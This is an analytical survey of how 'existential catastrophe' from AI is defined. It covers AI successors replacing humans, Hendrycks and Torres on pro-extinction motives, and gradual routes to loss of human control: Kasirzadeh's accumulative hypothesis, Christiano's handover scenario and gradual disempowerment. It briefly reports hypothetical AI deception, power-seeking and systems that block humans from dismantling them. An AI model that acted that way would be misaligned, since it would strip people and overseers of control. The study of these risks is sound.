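Greaves gives two reasons why human extinction would be so much worse than the extinction of another species. Humans have a greater capacity for well-being than most animals. They are also more intelligent, which has let them develop technology that supports far more people at a higher standard of living and might one day take them beyond the Earth. Neither reason depends on belonging to a particular species. If a successor had the same sentience (the capacity to feel) and intelligence, the world would keep what made human survival so valuable, so the end of *Homo sapiens* need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view.

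Among definitions based on extinction alone, Greaves therefore favors the premature extinction of "Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life", which adds "sentient" to Bostrom's phrase. "Earth-originating" refers to ancestry, so people who had moved to another planet would still count, but a flourishing alien civilization would not make up for our disappearance.

The argument depends on the word "impartial". Someone who values human beings because they are human, much as people value their own relatives, can accept all of Greaves's factual claims and still think that no successor could make up for the loss of humanity. Greaves acknowledges this partial point of view but does not base the definition on it.

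### Three ways for *Homo sapiens* to end

Suppose people slowly evolve, or alter themselves, until they could no longer have children with anyone alive today. Nobody dies early and no generation notices a break. Bostrom and Greaves agree that this is not in itself a catastrophe, and it is hard to see who has lost anything. Bostrom goes further and says that permanently ruling out any such change may itself be an existential catastrophe, so a permanent ban could count as one even if it were meant to keep people human. Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks also includes a harmful version of this change, in which people become more fertile and less intelligent, although he thought evolution was far too slow for this to matter.

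In the second case, which is much harder to accept, AI painlessly kills every human and then builds a flourishing civilization of conscious AIs. In the invented units used earlier, the human future is worth 1,000. Suppose 10 of those units come from the remaining lives of people now alive and 990 from everything after them, and that the AIs' future would also be worth 990. Expected value then falls by 1%, from 1,000 to 990. Under Greaves's test, the death of every human would count as a smaller loss than the terrible war in the earlier example, which reduced expected value by 2%.

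That result assumes certainty that the AIs have good lives. If they feel nothing, their civilization is worth 0, so the result depends on how likely each possibility is.

| Probability that the AIs flourish | Expected value afterwards | Share lost | Existential at α = 50%? | Existential at α = 90%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 990 | 1% | No | No |
| 90% | 891 | 10.9% | No | No |
| 30% | 297 | 70.3% | Yes | No |
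| 5% | 49.5 | 95% | Yes | Yes |

Two people who agreed on everything except whether machines can be conscious could disagree about whether human extinction would be an existential catastrophe.

They could also disagree because of their values. If someone assigns 600 of the 1,000 units to the survival of human beings as such, replacing humans with AIs is an existential disaster at the 50% threshold, however happy the AIs are. In 2002, Bostrom left open whether a desirable future must include most people now alive. If it must, killing them all is an existential disaster. The definition can exclude the death of every human only if it is combined with a view about value under which successors are an adequate replacement.

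Killing all humans would not become acceptable just because it was classed as "not existential". Bostrom says there are moral ends besides preventing existential catastrophe. The Future of Humanity Institute limits its strongest claim about reducing existential risk to "deontologically permissible methods", meaning methods that violate no moral duty, and killing eight billion people would violate one.

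In the third case the AIs that replace us feel nothing. Under Greaves's extinction-based definition this is a catastrophe because sentient life has ended. It is also a catastrophe for Bostrom, but for a different reason. His description of intelligence doesn't mention feeling, so "humanity" in his sense has survived, but as the flawed realization described earlier. Greaves allows that even this need not be an existential catastrophe if the unfeeling AIs went on to create large numbers of other beings with good lives.

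This third case reveals an awkward classification in the 2002 list. Bostrom puts "badly programmed superintelligence" under "bangs", in which Earth-originating intelligent life dies out. In his example, people ask a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem and it turns the solar system into a giant calculator. But that machine comes from Earth and is extremely intelligent, so if it counts as "life", intelligent life has not gone extinct, and if it doesn't, flourishing AIs can't be our successors either. Under the 2013 classes, the calculator could instead be a flawed realization, but then one of the best-known stories about AI killing everyone would not be classed as extinction.

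Bostrom also considers the possibility that a new intelligent species could evolve after humans are gone, since the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years or so. That species would also be Earth-originating and intelligent, but Bostrom replies that it is far from certain to evolve and might lack the qualities we have reason to value.

### Hendrycks: would utilitarians risk human extinction?

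In September 2026 the question of successors became part of a public argument about AI companies. On September 8, as Franzen (2026) reports in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both that company and OpenAI, a previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". The next day Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published an essay on why some people at such companies might be willing to gamble. The argument of Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, runs roughly as follows:

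1. Many AI developers lean toward total utilitarianism.
2. That theory has "species impartiality". Well-being counts equally whether a human or an AI has it.
3. The universe could contain enormous numbers of blissful AIs.
4. The theory could therefore recommend replacing humans with AIs.
5. So utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to bring such a future about.

Bostrom's figures from 2013 help to show why the third premise is so persuasive to a total utilitarian. He estimated that the reachable universe could support at least 10³⁴ years of biological human life. If minds ran mainly on computers, the lower bound rose to 10⁵⁴ years of experience, which is 10²⁰ times as much. Anyone who simply adds up well-being, and thinks digital minds can have it, will conclude that almost all the value of the future lies in digital minds.

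The first and last steps are claims about people, and they are harder to establish than the philosophical steps between them. People who lean toward a theory may not act on its most extreme implication, and Hendrycks accepts that some employees would shy away from it. The argument still shows a real gap in the technical term. A developer who accepted the first four steps could risk human extinction and sincerely deny that this added much existential risk, provided the AIs were likely to flourish.

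As an alternative to impartiality, Hendrycks (2026) proposes a theory called Eigenism, which holds that an agent should weigh others' well-being by how closely they are connected to it. He first works this out for AIs, which need some way to value their own copies and updated versions, and then extends it to humans. If people and AIs built up a deep shared history, human flourishing could become part of what an AI had reason to want for itself. On this view, humans have no duty to treat an unrelated AI's bliss as equal to their own survival.

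*Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*, a 2026 essay, objects that Eigenism makes concern depend on similarity, and asks in its subtitle whether you really matter 360 billion times more than a foreign stranger. This objection weakens Eigenism more than it weakens the warning about AI companies, because a person can want humanity to survive without accepting a general formula for favoring whatever resembles them.

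Some of the most direct replies came from effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and that has many utilitarians in it. In the online discussion *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, one participant recommended the essay as a well-informed criticism that the movement needed to be able to answer. Others answered it:

- Effective altruists worry about human extinction "almost obsessively", so it is misleading to suggest that they would generally be glad to see happy AIs take over.
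- A utilitarian can want humans to survive and stay in control, because AIs might have no well-being, or might suffer, or might fail to create a good future.
- Hendrycks takes impartiality to be wrong because it leads to a conclusion he dislikes. Slave owners would have disliked its conclusions too.
- A misaligned superintelligence would not maximize anyone's well-being, so even people who want AI successors need to solve alignment first.

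The second reply has some force, because in the table above replacement is a catastrophe even at the strict threshold if the AIs have a 5% chance of flourishing. But it makes the case for human survival depend on doubts about whether AIs would flourish. If evidence that AIs were happy removed those doubts, a pure total utilitarian would have to favor replacement. A commenter in the same discussion objected to the fourth reply, saying that someone could give a superintelligence the goal of maximizing its own well-being. These are forum comments, so they are weak evidence of what people who build AI systems believe.

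### Torres: does the definition serve a posthuman future?

Émile P. Torres, whose 2015 article on the definition came up earlier, makes a more sweeping charge. Hendrycks is worried about people who hold a certain moral theory, while Torres (2026), in *AI Safety, Explained*, locates the problem in the term "existential risk" itself. With a step from an essay of October 6, the argument is:

1. Bostrom introduced "existential risk" for any event that would prevent a cosmic utopia full of digital posthumans.
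2. AI safety grew out of the study of existential risk. Its central problem, alignment, is to ensure that superintelligence doesn't cause an existential catastrophe.
3. An "aligned" superintelligence is therefore one that brings about the utopia.
4. Biological humans would soon die out in a world that posthumans ran.
5. The ultimate aims of AI safety are therefore broadly "pro-extinctionist".

Torres restricts the conclusion to the field "as traditionally conceived". The history in Beard and Torres's *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* supports that restriction. The paper divides the study of existential risk into three waves, the first of which rested on an explicitly transhumanist and techno-utopian worldview.

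Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe, but his definition doesn't require anybody to become digital. In a note to his 2013 paper, he says that a civilization is technologically mature if it could easily and quickly develop the relevant technologies, whether or not it chooses to use them. Biological humans who knew how to upload their minds but preferred not to would qualify as mature. Whether their future was what Bostrom calls a "flawed realization" would depend on one's values, and a strict total utilitarian might well say that it was.

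Step 3 holds only if safety researchers use "existential catastrophe" in Bostrom's sense, and some don't. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* (2020) reports that the safety researcher Andrew Critch prefers to use "existential risk" for extinction, and knows that this departs from Bostrom's definition. Even a researcher who accepts the broad definition may be working to prevent one kind of catastrophe it covers, such as everybody dying, without wanting a posthuman utopia.

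*"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) quotes the Vox journalist Sigal Samuel's definition of AI successionists as people who regard AI as humanity's rightful heir and would hand over the world to it even if humans went extinct. Torres thinks this label hides a larger group, who reject replacement by newly built AIs but want to become posthuman by merging with machines or uploading their minds. Some of them hold what Torres calls the "coexistence view", that ordinary humans could live alongside posthumans. Torres finds this implausible, because ordinary humans would be useless to the posthumans and would use up resources the posthumans wanted.

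Torres is predicting how posthumans would behave, and assumes that usefulness would decide who gets to live. Someone who holds the coexistence view can reply that posthumans who began as us might keep some loyalty to us, or keep our laws. Neither side can test this. Even if Torres is right about where the plan would lead, its supporters may not want that outcome, and Torres concedes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would probably never say in public that our species should die out. Bostrom's definition would not settle the dispute, because humanity in his sense would have survived even if coexistence failed, as long as the posthumans flourished.

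Public remarks in October 2026 added to the dispute. Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader" (a bootloader is the small program that starts up a computer). As Torres (2026) recounts in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, the AI critic Gary Marcus took this to mean that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. Musk didn't say that people must die, but he described success without mentioning them. The writer Scott Alexander, arguing for time to solve alignment, warned that a permanent ban on smarter-than-human AI would mean "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". Torres takes this as confirmation that never building superintelligence would count as an existential catastrophe. It may well count as one, because it would be permanent stagnation, but it doesn't follow that Alexander wants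 humans to disappear, since he also wants humanity to avoid an early grave.

### When the technical meaning is the narrower one

Some people whom these arguments might seem to cover are talking literally about human deaths. Franzen reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. Hubinger was not replying to Hendrycks or Torres, and his estimate doesn't show what he thinks of AI successors in principle. But it was about the end of human beings, and people outside the field could understand it without learning a special meaning of "humanity".

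In ordinary English, "humanity" does not include successors. The philosophical paper *'Humanity'*, which discusses extinction, cites a dictionary that defines humanity as all living human beings collectively, and predicts that most people would say roughly the same. By that definition, humanity does not survive the death of the last human, whatever happens afterward. The technical meaning of "existential risk" is broader than the public one on most other points, but narrower on successors.

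Whether intelligent successors count could change a decision. Suppose one plan for developing AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone and leaving no successor. A second plan has a 20% chance of killing everyone, made up of a 19% chance that flourishing AIs take our place and a 1% chance that no successor survives. On an impartial view of value, the second plan cuts existential risk from 5% to 1% while making human extinction four times as likely.

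## Gradual harm as a route to existential catastrophe

Many of the catastrophes in this debate arrive suddenly, as when a superintelligence turns the solar system into a calculator or a regime takes over the world. Ord comes close to making suddenness part of the definition, since he treats a true existential catastrophe as the moment in history at which humanity failed. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, quotes his remark that a catastrophe is "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events" that is bad in total.

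Researchers usually class the everyday harms of AI, such as deepfakes, discrimination, mass surveillance and lost jobs, as "social" or "ethical" risks rather than existential ones, because each affects a limited number of people or leaves them able to recover. Kasirzadeh cites as one example a 2023 CNN interview with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google to speak about existential risk. Hinton said his concern was different from Timnit Gebru's concerns about AI ethics, which he did not think were "existentially serious".

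Since 2019, several writers have argued that social harms could together amount to an existential catastrophe or gradually lead to one. This doesn't change the meaning of "existential risk", because they propose a different cause for the same outcome. Bostrom had already considered slow causes in 2002, when he wrote that a "whimper", one of his categories of existential risk, might take a long time to play out, and that choices people made much earlier could decide whether it happened.

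### Kasirzadeh's two hypotheses

Under what Kasirzadeh calls the decisive hypothesis, existential risk from superintelligence is the possibility of abrupt, large-scale events that cause human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and gradually weaken society's resilience "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse".

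| | Decisive | Accumulative |
|---|---|---|
| Source | One superintelligence | Many AI systems, each causing local trouble |
| Spread | Reaches nearly every part of society | Travels through particular clusters of linked systems |
| Development | Accelerates in one direction with nothing to check it | Harms interact, and society slowly loses its ability to correct itself |
| End | Extinction or unrecoverable decline | Unrecoverable collapse after a trigger |

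The accumulative hypothesis also ends with an event, so it conflicts with Ord's remark less than its name suggests. The two hypotheses differ mainly over why the last event is so destructive. A superintelligence could destroy a healthy society, while the trigger in the accumulative case may be something that a healthy society would have survived.

Kasirzadeh's wording is also narrower than the usual definition of an existential catastrophe, because it refers to a collapse rather than to any permanent loss of potential. A stable world dictatorship would be such a loss without being a collapse, so anyone who thinks small harms could add up to one has to widen the hypothesis slightly.

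### From a local fault to collapse

Kasirzadeh takes the mechanism from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex system affect one another. It has five steps:

1. Something disturbs one part of the system, such as a bug in an AI model that other software relies on.
2. The disturbance spreads through connections. One small trading error can set off a chain of automated trades, and one failed power station can overload its neighbors.
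3. Feedback amplifies it. Governments increase surveillance, citizens resist, and governments respond with still more surveillance.
4. The system reaches a threshold beyond which a small push has a very large effect. Kasirzadeh compares this to glass that shatters under rising pressure.
5. The system collapses and cannot return to its earlier state.

The hypothesis allows for partial recoveries, as long as each round of trouble tends to leave society more fragile than before.

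To illustrate this, Kasirzadeh imagines the year 2040, when AI assistants and networked devices run much of daily life. Five kinds of harm have been growing for years:

- AI systems manipulate people with deepfakes and personal propaganda, and rational public debate has become almost impossible.
- Security has broken down. Criminals get into household devices and use them to attack power grids, small laboratories use AI to design pathogens, and people can't tell whether a message really comes from a friend.
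- Democracies and dictatorships alike practice mass surveillance. People censor themselves and no longer trust their institutions.
- Nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025 have disappeared, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into a bloc that the United States leads and another around China.
- Governments and companies routinely violate people's rights, through breaches of privacy and discriminatory profiling.

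Then a cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash already unstable financial markets, and people riot. Years of disinformation have left the public too divided to restore order. AI systems fail in hospitals and communication networks, governments turn to their own emergencies, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Kasirzadeh calls the cyberattack the tipping point, but engineers can repair power grids and markets have recovered from crashes before. The damage threatens to become permanent only later, when countries can no longer organize a joint response. Even then, Kasirzadeh claims only "the potential for irreversible collapse". The scenario includes no reason why the survivors couldn't rebuild over the following centuries.

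Kasirzadeh considers a version of this objection, which is that earlier civilizations collapsed without ending humanity or its prospects, and replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected. COVID-19 began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains around the world. The pandemic is good evidence that trouble can spread, but weaker evidence that the damage would last, since the world economy was growing again in 2021.

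### Christiano: losing control by degrees

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a slow route to catastrophe. He thinks failure would probably differ from the stereotype of a powerful, malicious AI that surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage. His account has two parts.

In the first part, machine learning makes people much better at getting "what we can measure". As *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* summarizes the mechanism, goals that are easy to measure are already easier to pursue than goals that aren't, and AI widens the gap. Society then pursues the measurable goals well past the point where they match what people want. For example, a company can easily measure how long people use an app, but not whether the app improves their lives. The critic doesn't think this is likely enough to worry about, but admits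 that none of the objections is decisive.

The first part of Christiano's account describes gradual harm. In the second part, training produces patterns of behavior that tend to expand their own influence, and these eventually cause sudden breakdowns.

In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano explained why people might be unable to reverse a gradual handover. By then they would have built a collective system far more powerful than themselves. They would have no alternative to it, and it could stop them if they tried to dismantle it. Almost all of the "people" doing anything in the world, by which he presumably means mostly machines, would oppose going back. This explains what would actively prevent recovery, which the 2040 scenario leaves open.

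### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a route to existential catastrophe in which people end up "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". This route doesn't require a trigger, a collapse or an AI system that plots to take power.

Kulveit and colleagues start by explaining why economies and states serve people at all, even imperfectly. One reason is that people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The other, which they think does more for people, is that economies and states depend on people for work, taxes and military service, and so have to keep them alive and reasonably cooperative. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

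People and the economy depend on each other. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the United States' gross domestic product (GDP), and pay for labor has stayed near 60% of GDP for over a century. A customer can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas work to supply it, and can pay for it mainly because the customer works too. If AI does nearly all the work, wages no longer give people the money they use to influence what the economy produces. This could happen even if no company wants it, because a firm that keeps people in charge of its decisions may lose business to one that doesn't.

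Governments built schools and extended political rights partly because they needed educated workers and motivated soldiers. "Rentier states", which live largely on income such as oil revenue, provide the best evidence of what happens without this need. They tax their citizens little, have less reason to listen to them, and can use the money to keep the elite and the army loyal. Kulveit and colleagues expect profits from AI to have a similar effect. AI could also replace police officers and soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. Even totalitarian governments have so far needed people to staff their security forces.

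The comparison with oil supports only a tendency. Norway has a great deal of oil and remains a democracy, so institutions that were strong before the oil money arrived can survive it. But a fully automated state, unlike an oil state, would not need human officials and soldiers.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that having the state tax AI companies and share out the money would shift the burden onto the state just as its own reasons to serve people are weakening. Citizens would depend on the government for their income when it no longer needed their taxes. Culture might not protect people either. In the past, an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to die out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading one that harmed every human who believed it.

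Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than they are today, but their share of influence shrinks toward zero. Almost all economic activity might serve AI operations unrelated to human needs. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford food, energy or land because AI systems use these resources more profitably, and extinction could follow.

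*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Tkeshelashvili et al., 2026) summarizes a distinction by Bales between three things AI systems might do to people. They might dominate people by actively exercising power over them, incapacitate them, leaving them without the power to get things worth having, or disenfranchise them by playing the key role in deciding humanity's future. Relative disempowerment could involve disenfranchisement alone.

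Kulveit and colleagues count even the version in which people live comfortably as an enormous loss of human potential, so they are using "existential" in the broad sense, which covers more than extinction. Someone who accepted flourishing AIs as humanity's successors might not regret an economy that served those AIs.

### A catastrophe without a decisive event

Gradual disempowerment fits badly with Ord's remark about a single decisive event. Suppose the future is worth 1,000 of the invented units used earlier. Humanity then loses influence in 25 unforeseeable steps, each of which removes 10% of the remaining expected value. After the last step the future is worth about 72, a loss of 93%. No single step comes near the 50% threshold in Greaves's test, but together they pass even the 90% threshold.

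If an existential catastrophe has to be a short event, humanity in this example loses nearly everything without suffering one. It seems better to let a long process count as one event, as historians do with wars.

The result changes if expected value takes foreseeable later steps into account. Suppose the third step makes the remaining 22 practically certain. Expected value then drops immediately from 810 to 72, a loss of 91%, so the third step is an existential catastrophe by itself. That step could be a tax reform or a procurement decision that few people noticed, and daily life might hardly have changed by then.

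### Replies to the argument

Tom Davidson wrote a long reply in 2025, *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, and warned that it was very rough. Davidson thinks that the most convincing versions of the argument either rely on misaligned AI or end with a small number of people holding the power. The main objections are:

- People would lose their wages, but some would still own capital, and AI could invest it for them. Governments could also tax any income that AI systems earned at more than 50%.
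- If people still have most of the money, they decide which cultural products succeed, even if AI makes nearly all of them.
- A few dozen people run the leading states and AI companies. With truthful AI advisers, they would see their own loss of power coming and have every reason to prevent it.
- A slow problem gives people time to study it and respond, with help from AI.

Davidson guesses that scenarios in which researchers solve technical alignment but all humans still lose power are about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. Handing decisions to AI might also be good for people, if the AI were wiser than they are and served their interests.

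In *Gradual disempowerment, shell games and flinches*, from February 2025, Kulveit had already compared similar replies to a shell game, in which the hard part of the problem is always under a different cup. People who are told that workers will lose economic power answer that the state will redistribute wealth. If told that the state will have less reason to care about them, they answer that culture and democratic institutions will hold it to account. Each answer is reasonable on its own, but all of these systems are becoming less dependent on people at the same time. Kulveit also doubts that an ordinary person's AI adviser would represent them faithfully, because powerful companies and governments will have built it.

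This reply works better against the hope that ordinary citizens will keep their influence than against Davidson's point about the people at the top. Formal authority can become empty. Britain's tax office still collects money in the King's name, although the King has almost no say in how the government spends it. But English kings lost that power partly through a civil war and a revolution, so the example doesn't show that rulers lose power without noticing.

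Davidson also tried to build the strongest version of the argument and found it more convincing than expected. In that version, AI systems waste resources on worthless projects but don't seek power. Companies that use them gain an advantage over their rivals, and people adopt beliefs that justify what they are already doing: that AI preferences deserve respect, that the distant future doesn't matter, and that anyone who warns them is attacking their status. The minority who want truthful AI deploy less of it and control a shrinking share of resources.

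Much of this disagreement is about timing. Davidson expects evidence of harm to arrive while people can still act on it. Kulveit and colleagues fear that the same process will weaken elections, protest and public debate, the usual ways societies correct their mistakes. If Davidson is right, a few people will probably end up with nearly all the power, which could still be an existential catastrophe if nobody could ever take it from them.

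Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kasirzadeh's work and that of Kulveit and colleagues are too deterministic about technology. In their scenarios, Jedlička argues, feedback only makes things worse, and society slides toward disaster without serious opposition. Many movements in history have resisted a technology or changed how people used it. Jedlička borrows the image of an invention opening a door, which people can then decide whether to walk through.

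The charge is fair about emphasis but a little too strong. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries and says that society's ability to correct itself weakens over time, which assumes it has some. Kulveit and colleagues ask directly whether people would notice and coordinate, and give reasons why they might fail. But neither account describes in detail what a large movement against AI would do, and such a movement could change the outcome completely.

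Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean a sharp break in society caused by people expecting very powerful AI, whether or not it ever arrives. Similarly, customers who expect a sound bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Jedlička doesn't conclude that resistance would make the future safe. A revolt against AI might stop gradual disempowerment, or it might start a conflict that does more damage.

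### Hazards and risk factors

Kasirzadeh and Kulveit describe whole routes to catastrophe, but a more modest claim is that social harms make an existential catastrophe more likely. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) lists eight speculative hazards and "failure modes" (ways a system can fail): weaponization, enfeeblement, eroded epistemics, badly specified goals, value lock-in, unexpected new abilities, deception and power-seeking.

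Enfeeblement happens when people hand over so many important tasks to machines that they lose the know-how to govern themselves. Hendrycks and Mazeika compare it to the film *WALL-E*, in which machines look after passive, helpless people. Eroded epistemics happens when misinformation and manipulative AI make humanity less rational. Hendrycks and Mazeika say these hazards contribute to existential risk, not that each is an existential catastrophe. Enfeeblement could be one if it were permanent, but a less rational public is easier to see as a cause of some later disaster.

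Their formula for risk shows where social harms might come in:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability ÷ Ability to cope.

An engineered virus is a hazard. Distrust of doctors makes a population more vulnerable to it, and a paralyzed government reduces the ability to cope. The formula is a way of organizing ideas and can't be used to calculate a probability. Hendrycks and Mazeika use the multiplication sign only to show that the parts interact.

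Ord calls something an existential risk factor if it makes an existential catastrophe more likely or reduces people's ability to respond to one. It may not be an existential risk itself. The standard example is a war between great powers. Humanity would probably survive the war, but the countries fighting it might use nuclear weapons or develop worse weapons.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, apply this idea to AI that already existed or was close to deployment. In their account, a race between states to build AI raises the risk of war, encourages developers to neglect safety, and takes attention away from other dangers. Social media algorithms reward anger and make politics more polarized, so legislatures find it harder to pass laws against any serious threat. Misinformation makes people less likely to accept vaccines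 in a pandemic. Surveillance weakens society too, but it could also help create a permanent repressive regime, which would itself be an existential catastrophe.

They also don't expect AI to have much effect on the risk from asteroids or supervolcanoes, except by weakening governments' general ability to respond to disasters. So their account passes part of the test Sartori recommends, which is to ask what a concept excludes.

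### Does nearly every harm count?

If anything that weakens society adds to existential risk, then nearly every harm does. A biased loan program makes its victims trust banks a little less, which slightly weakens cooperation, which might matter in some future emergency. People could make a similar argument about traffic jams. A term this broad can't help anyone decide what to work on first.

Kasirzadeh accepts that not all social risks have existential implications and limits the accumulative hypothesis to "critically significant" ones. But she doesn't say how to identify these risks, and leaves the choice of threshold to later research.

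A better reply is to ask how much a harm changes the probability of an outcome from which humanity can't recover. Write P(C, F) for the probability of an existential catastrophe if a factor F is present, and P(C, not F) for the probability if it is absent and the world is otherwise as similar as possible. The factor's contribution is

P(C, F) − P(C, not F).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century is 10% without a great-power war and 12% with one. The war adds two percentage points, which is enormous. A biased loan program that raised the risk from 10% to 10.0000001% would technically be a risk factor too, but its effect would be undetectable, and it would be absurd to call the program an existential issue. Its injustice to the people it refused would still be reason enough to fix it, and calling it existential would not strengthen the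 case.

Carbon emissions are a hard case because their status as a risk factor depends on whether the writer means a single system or everything of its kind, which writers should specify. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite an estimate that training one language model produced 300,000 kilograms of carbon dioxide, about as much as 125 round trips by air between New York and Beijing. The world emits tens of billions of tonnes a year, so one such model makes no measurable difference to the chance of a climate catastrophe. The technology industry as a whole might make a measurable difference, since another estimate they cite puts its share of greenhouse gas emissions in 2020 at 3% to 3.6%.

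Hendrycks and Mazeika would object to requiring a direct chain from one cause to one disaster, because accidents in complex systems usually have many interacting causes. The probability test doesn't require such a chain because it compares the probability of existential catastrophe with and without the factor, and feedback and side effects can account for part of the difference.

AI can also reduce existential risk. It can detect cyberattacks as well as launch them, and might help governments respond to other dangers. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen deliberately set most of these benefits aside and don't try to work out the net effect. They identify ways AI could raise existential risk, but don't show that today's AI raises it overall.

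### Has anyone measured the increase?

No one appears to have measured how much deepfakes, surveillance or automation change the probability of an existential catastrophe. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen trace causal links without estimating their strength. Kasirzadeh lists quantification as an open problem and suggests starting with computer simulations.

The available estimates are personal judgments. Kulveit and colleagues quote Andrew Critch's 2024 estimate of a 50% chance that humanity will gradually give up control to AI and go extinct as a result, with the last people most likely dying between 2040 and 2050. This can't be compared directly with Davidson's guess of "ten times less likely", because Critch's estimate is about extinction, while Davidson's is about all humans losing power if technical alignment works.

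Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP separately from labor and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, how much popular culture people still create, and how complex new laws are. These measures could show that human influence was shrinking, but not whether people could still regain it. Kulveit and colleagues list the location of any tipping points as a research question. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that even for military AI, gradual disempowerment still needs a formal framework that clearly defines it.

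Researchers have begun to measure disempowerment in individual users. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines real conversations with language models for signs of it, such as a distorted view of reality or value judgments that aren't really the user's own. Deferring to an AI doesn't count by itself, since taking good advice can leave a person better off. The study treats Kulveit and colleagues' scenario as a more permanent, structural and pervasive form of disempowerment than the one it measures. A rise in conversations with these signs would be a warning, but researchers would still have to show how it is connected to a loss of control by humanity as a whole.

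Researchers can test the early links in many of these chains with ordinary methods. They could compare vaccination rates in places with more and less online misinformation, or check whether polarized legislatures respond more slowly to emergencies. The last link, in which a poor response leads to a disaster that humanity never recovers from, is much harder to test because no such disaster has ever happened.

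## Erosion and lock-in of human values

People could keep control of their institutions and still lose the things they wanted that control for. Writers on AI describe three ways this could happen, but often don't distinguish between them. In value drift, each generation cares a little less about friendship, for example, and a little more about something else, until our descendants' values have little in common with ours. In value erosion, people may still want friends, but anyone who makes time for them falls behind rivals who don't. In value lock-in, one set of values, perhaps including today's ideas about friendship, becomes practically impossible to change.

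Drift and lock-in are opposite worries, the first that values will keep changing and the second that they will stop. Preventing one can cause the other. For example, a government that trained every AI system to preserve present values would stop drift by locking those values in.

The phrase "systematic value erosion from competition" comes from the political scientist Allan Dafoe, whose *AI Governance* (2018) listed it as a fourth source of catastrophic risk from advanced AI, after totalitarianism, war between great powers and AI systems that don't share human values. Humanity could escape the first three and still face the fourth. Each company, state or person would repeatedly have to choose between its final values, meaning the things it wants for their own sake, and adapting to the competition to gain power and wealth.

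Dafoe (2020), in a later essay also called *AI Governance*, treats erosion as a general form of the pressure on racing developers to neglect safety. Competitors face the same pressure to give up anything else people value that lowers performance, such as privacy, relative equality or a market without monopolies. Dafoe (2022) cites the example of talking points that Mark Zuckerberg prepared for Congress, according to which breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. By this argument, Americans who wanted more competition at home would have to accept less of it so that American companies could compete with Chinese ones.

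### From erosion to existential catastrophe

Losing some privacy to competition is clearly not an existential catastrophe. To show that value erosion could be one, in the sense of a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, an argument needs four premises:

1. The things that competition would remove make up most of what the future could be worth.
2. Competition that involves AI would in fact remove them.
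3. Nobody could coordinate to stop this.
4. Nobody could ever bring them back.

The plausibility of the first premise depends on what people would lose. Few people think that nearly all the value of the future depends on competitive markets. An essay on Slate Star Codex Abridged considers a much larger loss, in which trillions of digital minds compete brutally and can edit themselves and each other. It argues that they would cut out love, family, art and hobbies, because none of these is as productive as work. The essayist suspects that Bostrom has an even worse outcome in mind, in which consciousness disappears too. Most people would accept the first premise if nobody felt anything, but they might not if the minds were conscious and merely hardworking. According to the essay, the economist Robin Hanson thinks such a future would not necessarily be so bad.

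In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe explains why competition might remove what people value. When one group gains an advantage, the others have to copy that group or lose their resources to it. But competition can preserve things that cost money if people will pay for them. Parents pay extra for a safe car seat, for example, so manufacturers compete on safety. This protection works only while people with such preferences have money to spend, and the argument for gradual disempowerment gives reason to doubt that they always will.

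The speed of economic growth matters as well. Suppose two groups start out equally rich. One spends part of its income on things it enjoys, and its wealth grows by 4% a year, while the other reinvests everything, and its wealth grows by 5%. After a century, the first group still owns about 28% of their combined wealth. If AI raised the growth rates to 40% and 50%, the first group would own about 0.1% after a century. It would still be vastly richer than when it started, but, like Bostrom's hobbyists, it would depend on secure property rights.

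Whether strong groups could take from weak ones depends partly on weapons. The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), discusses the possibility that defense becomes much easier than attack, especially between star systems. Weak groups could then hold their territory indefinitely, even if they were inefficient. This would undermine the second premise, but it would also make the initial division of territory extremely important.

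Dafoe doesn't accept the third premise in its strong form. In 2018 he wrote that the right institutions could greatly reduce all four of the risks he described and plausibly eliminate them. To prevent erosion, such institutions might need worldwide reach, as Bostrom argued again in *The future of human evolution* (2004). Dafoe is unsure whether it would help that erosion is slow. People would have more time to notice it and respond, but it might never seem urgent enough to act on.

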